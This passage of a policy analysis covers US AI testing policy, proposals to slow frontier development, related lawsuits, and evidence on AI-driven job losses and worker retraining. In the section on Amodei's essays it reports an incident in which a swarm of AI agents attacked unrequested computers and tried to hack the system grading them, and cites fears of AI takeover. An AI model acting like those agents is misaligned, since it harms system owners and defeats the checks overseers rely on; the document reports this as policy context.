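Bryson thinks Gates's call for national and international bodies is good but needs funding. She objects that most countries have already started this work, and that pretending otherwise makes it less effective. Unlike Etzioni, she doubts part of the diagnosis. She mentions a European Central Bank researcher who is studying whether generative AI marks a break with the internet, and says there is no evidence so far that it does. On Human Reserved, she thinks the job to keep for people is responsibility for every organisation and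 endeavour. She would tax the people who make money from AI rather than the robots, which she says nobody can count.

### Voluntary testing and no licensing

President Trump set the current federal policy on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave federal agencies 60 days to design a testing scheme that AI developers could join if they wished. The order provides for four steps:

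1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
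4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. News reports often describe them as a period before public release, but the public might wait longer.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share the job of designing the tests. The government also has a specialist testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Trump's order does not mention the centre, and its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role.

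The order gives nobody the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Trump added a clause stating that nothing in the testing section authorises compulsory licensing or advance permission for new models. If a test result is worrying, the government gets access to the model and defenders get an early warning, but the developer then decides whether to release it.

An official confirmed that the agencies had finished the framework by their August deadline but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House kept it private even after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

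On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to go through its framework for testing AI models. The framework covers only closed models, and Trump's advisers told the companies that the government would not test open-weight models for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The administration has since refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

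#### The administration's reasons

Trump attributes America's lead in AI to its talent and its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". An American licensing rule would make developers wait for official approval, but it could not make foreign rivals wait. The order refers to "global AI dominance" and to protecting American intellectual property from theft by "adversaries", but does not name China. The House Republican Policy Committee's one-page summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also refers only to foreign adversaries.

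The order also contains a serious security argument, which is that the models best at finding flaws in software are useful to the people who have to repair it. Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

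Suppose a new model can find hundreds of weaknesses in the software that hospitals use. If defenders get the model some weeks before everyone else, they can fix the worst weaknesses. If the government bans it, defenders lose the tool too, and a foreign model may expose the same weaknesses a few months later. On this view, a head start for defenders protects people better than a ban. Keeping the tests secret also has a plausible purpose, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do well on them.

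#### Gates's objection

In an interview with GeekWire, Gates asked what threshold the government was examining and what it would do when a model crossed it. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he said. He thought that if the process stayed voluntary, with no threshold and no consequence for crossing one, people would look back on this summer as the eye of the storm.

Taken literally, his objection is wrong on both counts, since there is a threshold and crossing it has a result. A narrower version still holds, because nobody outside a small group can judge whether the threshold is sensible, and a company that declines to take part breaks no law. The order also tells agencies to measure only cyber capabilities. A model could go through the whole process without anyone testing whether it could help someone design a pathogen, which is what Gates most wants governments to check.

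The government has been less gentle in practice. In mid-June the Commerce Department reportedly used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. At the end of the month OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the result a system of "soft compliance", in which the programme is voluntary in name but a company can hardly refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

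Companies can therefore face heavy consequences, which weakens Gates's charge that the policy is empty. But they have no published rule from which to predict those consequences. That weakens the administration's claim to have spared them burdensome regulation, because a licence with known conditions might be easier to plan for than a sudden order to withdraw a product. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint before the August meeting, asking how the White House evaluates models and calling for transparent rules in place of shifting instructions.

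The same events support Etzioni's case. A department with existing powers took two frontier models off the market within weeks, when a new agency would still have been setting up. But they also support Gates's case on coordination. In August the White House had put no single department or official in charge of AI regulation, and the national cyber director and the treasury and commerce secretaries were leading the work together. When GeekWire asked Gates whether he had taken his proposals to the administration, he answered, "you could tell me who at the White House I should be talking to".

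The scheme could be repaired while remaining voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first. Cleared officials would still decide, and the government would publish its criteria for trusted partners. These changes would make the tests more credible, but a developer could still ignore them.

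Trump seems unpersuaded that AI is very dangerous. In September he called claims that AI could seriously harm people a "hoax". Gates replied that the president was "in the place that everybody else is in", where people at first assume that AI resembles earlier technologies, according to CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* (2026). The reply was polite and probably tactical, since Gates needs the president's support for nearly everything he proposes.

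### Slowing development first

People who want to slow AI down object that agencies and tests may not keep up with it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

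Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for deciding that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. First, AI was already speeding up the development of its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

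Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thinks today's models are good subjects for that research, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He stressed that pacing development did not mean halting it, and he proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

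#### The November measures

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation and some steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily. He wants compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and he wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model's release and its training or use inside the company. These proposals are much closer to Gates's December letter than to the White House's policy.

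His most distinctive proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a public agency could extend, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Although no incident prompted it, the company has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend.

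Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
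|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

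The delays are short because the company's researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, while the new one sits unused. Delaying one pretraining run matters even less because all the other research continues, although Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is a little low.

Both sets of numbers come from one model of how AI will develop, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. His figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he considers generous. Even so, four months is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for and the years that Gates thinks his institutions will take to build. A waiting period would have to be far longer to replace preparation for job losses.

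#### Calls for a halt or a treaty

Some critics think Amodei has identified the danger and then declined to act on it. Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be proposing 50. Häggström, who wants to stop the car, corrected the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and that he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

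Lifland offers a fuller plan. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

Lifland also prefers a cap on the computing power that companies can devote to AI research over rules that block individual models when they become too capable for their safeguards. Blocking a model requires judging how dangerous it is, and he doubts that the science is good enough to avoid disputes about that. With a cap, officials would measure something more tangible, though the cap could still delay harmless research along with the dangerous kind.

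The case for a treaty depends heavily on how much time safety research needs. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a few extra months were enough, American companies could use up some of that lead and still be ahead. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, longer than any American lead could last, so China would have to slow down too. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

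Gates agrees with advocates of a slowdown that it would be desirable, but he doesn't think it is possible. "The geopolitical and economic incentives are pushing too hard to go full speed ahead," he writes, as quoted in ABC News' *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (2026). He told GeekWire that most people he talks to in the industry say they might slow down if everybody else did.

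Gates's pessimism about a slowdown is slightly at odds with his hope that China would follow an American ban on dangerous releases. Both views can be right, since a country gives up much less by holding back a few models than by slowing its whole industry. But an international body able to check compliance with a ban would already have some of the tools required for a slowdown. Gates could therefore build support for his organisation among people who want a treaty, even if he doesn't expect one.

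#### Two lawsuits

American companies that try to slow down together also face a legal problem. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs point mainly to Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreeing with Amodei's first essay on the day he published it. They also cite the employees' July statement.

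The plaintiffs object to a private deal between competitors. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They will have to persuade the court that there was a deal, since four executives can agree in public without making one. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty, and wrote in September that it would help if the government mediated talks between competitors or at least enabled them.

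On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking for a halt to further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

A company could therefore be taken to court both for slowing down with its rivals and for failing to stop. A federal law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would remove most of the legal risk of slowing down together, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also put a public authority in charge of the pace, as Gates and Amodei both want.

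### The factual questions that divide the four positions

- Will AI remove jobs so quickly and permanently that tax changes, retraining and wage support cannot cope?
- Can existing agencies deal with a dangerous model before it reaches a product or industry that they already regulate?
- Will developers accept voluntary tests, and act on bad results, when doing so costs them money?
- How far ahead of China is the United States, and how much of that lead would compulsory testing use up?
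- Does making AI safe need a few more months of research or many more years?
- Could the United States and China check that the other was keeping an agreement to slow down?

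## Will the job losses be large, fast and lasting?

Gates's call for early preparation assumes that the job losses will be large, fast and lasting. He could be right about one and wrong about another. Economists now have decent evidence on how many jobs AI has eliminated so far, but almost none on whether the losses will last, so they have to reason from earlier shocks.

### The national figures

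American unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell only because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Over the past year the workforce has shrunk by a million. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so a graduate who gives up applying is no longer counted. Retirement and lower immigration also shrink the workforce, and the headline figures don't show how much of the decline comes from people giving up. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, still called the November jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that an economy near full employment has few idle people left to hire.

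Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a widely quoted count of layoffs attributed to AI. Each month it adds up the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the count does not independently measure what caused each cut.

Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November, or 28 per cent, and for 142,393 between January and November, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The eleven-month total is 160 per cent higher than a year earlier, but still less than one in a thousand American jobs. The cuts were also spread very unevenly over the year. Employers had already blamed AI for 112,713 by the end of July, which leaves fewer than 9,000 for August, September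 and October combined. A few large announcements would more easily produce this pattern than steady automation would.

The mix of companies citing AI as a reason for job cuts is changing. In November it included insurers and makers of consumer products, the firm's Andy Challenger said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Announced cuts for all reasons are down 41 per cent this year, but more than half of that fall came from government, which had announced an unusually large number in 2025.

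Challenger's AI figure could be too high, since executives may prefer to tell investors that job cuts are due to automation rather than weak sales. It could also be too low, because it leaves out companies that stop filling vacancies without announcing it.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence for Gates's view comes from payroll records, which capture vacancies that go unfilled. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, used data from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The study tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

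The economists ranked occupations by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or assist with, and divided them into five groups. The ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, cautions that exposure alone does not predict job losses, so the economists compared how employment had changed for workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups, which include software developers, and in the other three.

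Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. The headline figures of 13 and 16 per cent in earlier versions of the study are not comparable, because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm.

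Experienced workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent. Gates describes the same pattern in the August essay without naming a study.

The economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), states, "We do not see widespread, economy-wide job displacement associated with AI." Employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent across all ages, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, so Challenger's count would miss most of the effect. A separate study of unemployment claims in California did find tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

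#### Rival explanations

Something other than AI may have caused the gap. The table gives the economists' estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 after adjusting for several other possible causes. It compares only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, so the starting figure differs slightly from 19 per cent.

| Adjustment | Why it might matter | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
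| None | – | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | Rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT | 18 |
| Suitability for remote work | Firms may find juniors harder to train at a distance | 15 to 17 |
| Share of workers with degrees | Something else may have hurt graduates | 9 |
| Interest rates, remote work and degrees together | – | 8, too uncertain to rule out zero |

Education is clearly the most serious rival explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, because AI is especially good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. If, on the other hand, disrupted schooling during the pandemic made recent graduates less employable, the smaller, adjusted gap is the better estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

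The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI, because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020, and 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to explain as a correction, which should have stopped once employment returned to its old level in late 2022.

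Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which companies keep their staff but hire few new people. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." A hiring freeze would hurt young people most, but on its own it does not explain why their employment grew in less exposed occupations. The losses are also concentrated in work where people hand whole tasks to AI rather than use it as an assistant, as one would expect if AI were part of the cause.

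The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024 it reached 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers the whole country. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. AI has probably reduced hiring of young office workers, but the nationwide effect is more likely to be below 19 per cent than above it.

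### Why unemployment has hardly moved

Large job losses in a small group of workers can barely change the national unemployment rate. In November 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). At an unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent, that implies a workforce of about 172 million, of whom about 166 million had jobs.

Suppose 8 per cent of workers, or 13.2 million people, are aged 22 to 25 (the share in the ADP sample is below 10 per cent). If 57 per cent of them work in the more exposed occupations, as in that sample when ChatGPT came out, that is about 7.6 million people. A 19 per cent shortfall would mean roughly 1.4 million missing jobs. If everyone who would have held one were unemployed instead, the national unemployment rate would be about 0.8 percentage points higher.

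That is an upper limit, because many of these people found other work, stayed in education or stopped looking. If a third of them became unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points over three and a half years, and it can move by 0.1 points in a single month. Low unemployment is therefore weak evidence against Gates.

By the same calculation, the economy is far from what he fears. To raise unemployment from 4 to 10 per cent, AI would have to put more than 10 million additional people out of work, about seven times the upper limit for job losses among young workers. That could happen only if the losses spread to older workers.

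### Evidence from other countries and from pay

Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a research review the ILO published in May 2026, they find little evidence so far of large-scale job losses due to generative AI. They give particular weight to Danish government registers, which cover the country's entire labour market and show practically no effect on earnings, hours or net job creation through 2024. They also cite a British study in which firms with high AI exposure cut junior positions, though its data came from LinkedIn and probably overrepresented professionals.

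The effect may be weak partly because employers see little extra output from workers who use AI, and so have little reason to think those jobs could be cut. In surveys, Korean workers who use generative AI save an average of 3.8 per cent of their working time, but they take part of the saving as leisure at work and do not produce much more.

These findings are good evidence about the AI of a few years ago. The Danish data end well before the release of the coding tools that changed Gates's mind, and the review came out before the Stanford economists' August update. The review's results count more against the claim that AI has already displaced many workers than against Gates's forecast.

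Workers' share of American income has fallen to a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). A separate official measure fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

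The fall in workers' share of national income fits Gates's prediction that a small group will collect most of the gains. But Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the fall began in 2001, long before generative AI (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The share was 66.2 per cent in 1960 and 53.7 per cent in early 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). It can fall even when pay rises, if profits rise faster. Over the past year, however, pay fell in real terms, since hourly wages grew by 3 per cent while prices rose by about 3.7 per cent.

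### How fast could the losses come?

The $20-an-hour worker in Gates's example earns $40,000 over a year of 2,000 hours. The employer also pays Social Security and Medicare taxes of 7.65 per cent, or $3,060, for a total of $43,060. The $10-an-hour robot costs $20,000, so replacing the worker saves $23,060 a year. Payroll tax accounts for about 13 per cent of that saving, so abolishing it would leave most of the incentive to switch to robots in place.

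How soon the company switches also depends on the costs of supervision and installation, which the hourly rates leave out. If a person on the same wage has to watch the robot for a quarter of its hours, supervision adds $10,765 a year and the saving drops to $12,295. If installing the robot and rearranging the work costs another $50,000, the company would recover that in a little over two years without supervision, but in about four years with it. Many firms would wait if the payback took four years, particularly if they expected next year's robot to be cheaper. Gates does not say where his $10 figure comes from, so the example explains the incentive but does not predict when companies will switch.

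Software doesn't have to be installed on a building site, but companies have still been slow to change how they work. The ILO review cites a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent said their firms used AI, yet more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expected a small increase. A 0.7 per cent cut across the United States would be slightly more than a million jobs.

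Executives may well be underestimating AI, which has improved faster than most people expected. But even if job losses were five times what they forecast, employment would fall by 3.5 per cent in three years. That would be a serious loss, though far smaller than that of the Great Depression.

A company can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. If 15 per cent of its staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it loses almost 40 per cent of its jobs in three years. This hurts the people who would have applied for those jobs. The Stanford shortfall grew by about four percentage points in a year, and at that pace it would reach roughly 27 per cent by mid-2028, although the economists make no such forecast. So far, AI seems to be affecting employment quickly for people starting a career but slowly for everyone else.

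### Would the losses last?

Many jobs will almost certainly disappear forever, as Gates writes, but most lasting technologies destroy some jobs permanently. It matters more whether the people who lose those jobs find others as good, and whether the economy ends up with less work for everyone.

The Great Depression is a poor guide to job losses from AI, and Gates mentions it mainly for contrast. When customers returned after the Depression, many employers still needed the same kinds of workers, but a company that has automated its accounts department will not rehire clerks just because sales improve.

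The move from farms to offices is a better comparison, because those jobs did not come back either. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900 and about 2 per cent in 2000, yet total employment grew enormously. The slow pace of the change helped, because children could take different work from their parents. Gates objects that AI can also do the thinking in the new jobs, but this depends on what AI will become, so employment figures cannot test it yet.

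Competition from Chinese imports was a faster shock. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American regions whose industries faced heavy Chinese competition with regions whose industries did not. They used China's exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of this competition from changes in American demand. In related work with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated that the United States lost between 2 and 2.4 million jobs to Chinese competition from 1999 to 2011. Yet national unemployment was only 4.6 per cent in 2006 and 2007, when the losses were well under way.

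The growth in imports levelled off around 2010, but the share of adults with jobs in the worst-hit regions was still depressed in 2019. In a 2025 paper, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues followed individual workers as well as places. The total number of jobs in those regions had more than recovered, but mainly because young adults and immigrants took new jobs in services such as health care and retail. Former factory workers rarely moved into those jobs, and on average they never fully made up their lost earnings.

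The job losses caused by import competition are the best historical support for Gates's fear. Even if AI doesn't leave the economy permanently short of work, a 50-year-old clerk could lose her career for good while national employment recovered. But import competition hit towns that depended on a few factories, while office workers are spread across large cities with many employers. They should find other work more easily, unless AI displaces workers at those employers at the same time, as Gates predicts.

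Gates also warns of harm to communities, saying that factory closures contribute to opioid overdose deaths. The best-known study of this is by Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2020. They examined 112 manufacturing counties in areas that had a car assembly plant in 1999. Plants closed in the areas around 29 of these counties and stayed open around the other 83. The researchers compared how overdose deaths changed in the two groups before and after the closures.

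Five years after a closure, the affected counties had 8.6 more opioid deaths a year per 100,000 working-age adults than they would otherwise have had, an increase of about 85 per cent. Before the closures, death rates had followed similar paths in affected and unaffected counties, which makes it more likely that the closures contributed. The study is a good reason to take concentrated job losses seriously. But a car plant often dominates its local economy, and these closures came while opioids were unusually easy to get, so the study can't be used to estimate how many people would die if the same number of jobs disappeared gradually across the whole country.

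### Figures to watch by 2028

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its figures every month on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, so a widening gap should be visible early. Any thresholds are partly arbitrary, but these would separate Gates's forecast from a milder one:

| Figure | Late 2026 or latest | Would support Gates | Would count against him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford shortfall for young exposed workers | 19 per cent | Above 25 per cent, with a similar gap opening for workers in their thirties | Below 10 per cent |
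| Rate at which exposed workers leave or lose jobs | Lower than in 2022 | Rising dismissals while the economy grows | No rise |
| National unemployment | 4.0 per cent | Above 6 per cent without a recession | About 4 per cent, with the workforce growing again |
| AI's effect on employment, as executives report it | Most report none; they forecast a 0.7 per cent cut over three years | A cut several times larger | No cut, or a gain |
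| Robots doing general building work | Gates guessed in August that capable robots were a couple of years away | Contractors buy them in large numbers | Only trials |
| New jobs for people who lose long-held ones | The next official survey should take place in January 2028 | Fewer find work, or they take much lower pay | Little change |

A recession before 2028 would raise unemployment whether or not Gates is right. The Stanford comparison would then be more useful than the national unemployment rate, because recessions usually hit construction and hospitality, where exposure to AI is low, at least as hard as office work. The survey of people who lost long-held jobs is the most direct evidence of whether the losses last, but by 2028 it will cover only the first few years after the loss.

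## Can governments prepare for job losses before they happen?

Gates writes in his August essay that "waiting until people are already displaced or underemployed will be too late". Opponents of new AI taxes argued in Fortune in June that such plans rest on "pure speculation about the future of the labor market". Help for workers raises the same worry, because officials cannot easily design a programme for people who still have their jobs.

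The United States has tried to help workers both before and during large job losses, and both efforts went wrong, for different reasons. Decades before the worst losses from imports, it created a programme for workers who lost their jobs to them. It rebuilt its unemployment benefits in the middle of the 2020 pandemic.

### A programme that came early

In 1962 President Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs and expected some Americans to lose their jobs to imports. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to help them. Together with unemployment benefit, it offered up to 75 per cent of a worker's old wage for a year, and another 26 weeks of payments to people in free training. According to Leibenluft (2026), *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, workers filed 26 applications in more than six years, and officials approved none of them.

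Congress had tightened the rules during negotiations. Workers had to show that trade agreements had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss, and the commission in charge interpreted even these rules strictly. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and in 1980 officials approved nearly 700,000 workers. In 1981 Congress cut the payments at President Reagan's request. His officials also applied the rules more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81 per cent to below 15 per cent.

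Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, was about 40 years old when Chinese competition destroyed as many as two million American jobs. Yet from 2004 to 2006 it covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

The programme missed its target, as critics of early action would expect, but the forecast behind it was correct. It failed mainly because workers had to prove why they had lost their jobs. That would be even harder with AI, because customs records show when imports rise, but no record shows why a company left a vacancy unfilled. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed that the Labor Department keep a list of occupations affected by automation. Leibenluft would rather make most of the help available to anyone who loses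 a job, whatever the reason. That seems better, because a government would no longer need to predict which jobs AI will take.

### Data that give early warning

In the December letter, Gates asks for federal money to track job losses caused by AI. Large American employers already provide some warning, because they must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Pawel Krolikowski and Kurt Lunsford of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland collected these notices back to 1990 and found that they helped predict new benefit claims and changes in unemployment, mostly one or two months ahead. That is enough time for an unemployment office to move staff to the telephones, but too little for a college to design a course.

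The notices also don't cover companies that shrink by not hiring, which is how AI seems to be affecting young workers so far. Payroll records do show this. States already collect wage records from nearly every employer each quarter to run unemployment insurance, but most don't ask what job each worker does. If they did, officials could see whether employment was falling among, say, paralegals in Ohio, without relying on a private payroll firm.

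### Retraining

People who lose a long-held job typically earn 15 to 25 per cent less every year until they retire, a total loss of about $220,000, according to The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group. As the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* explains, most of that loss comes from lower pay in the next job, so unemployment benefit does not cover it. Retraining could close the gap by qualifying people for better-paid work.

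Evaluations of TAA differ on whether it did. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012), prepared for the Labor Department, compared participants with similar unemployed people who were not eligible. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned either $3,300 less or about the same, depending on how the researchers chose the comparison group. Only 37 per cent of trainees found work in the field they had trained for. The researchers estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant.

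Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022) reached a more favorable result with a better comparison. Some Labor Department investigators approve applications much more readily than others, and workers cannot choose their investigator. Hyman used this chance variation, in records on 300,000 people, to separate the effect of approval from differences between the workers. Approved workers earned $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up about $10,000 in income while training. The annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year.

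The results conflict less than they seem to. The Century Foundation points out that some trainees spent up to two years in full-time courses, so a four-year study captures most of the cost and little of the benefit. D'Amico and Schochet also acknowledge that their trainees finished during a severe recession. Hyman's estimate is more convincing, but even $50,000 is less than a quarter of what a long-serving worker typically loses.

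Mathematica, a research firm, and its partners tested the main federal job-training programmes by randomly assigning more than 34,000 job seekers to three levels of help between 2011 and 2013. One group could use only basic services such as job listings, a second could also get advice from staff, and a third could get both and apply for training money. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues, 2015) found that staff help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100, or 7 to 20 per cent. The offer of training money brought no further gain within 30 months, perhaps partly because people in the other groups found training elsewhere. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) caution that the results might have been different in a stronger economy or with more generous funding.

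The trial also shows how long a government may wait for evidence. Congress ordered the evaluation in 1998 and wanted it by 2005, but the Bush administration did not award the contract until shortly before it left office, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that considers federal training ineffective. The 30-month results came out in 2017. After the same delay, a clerk who lost her job to AI at 45 would be 64 before Congress had proof of what helps workers like her.

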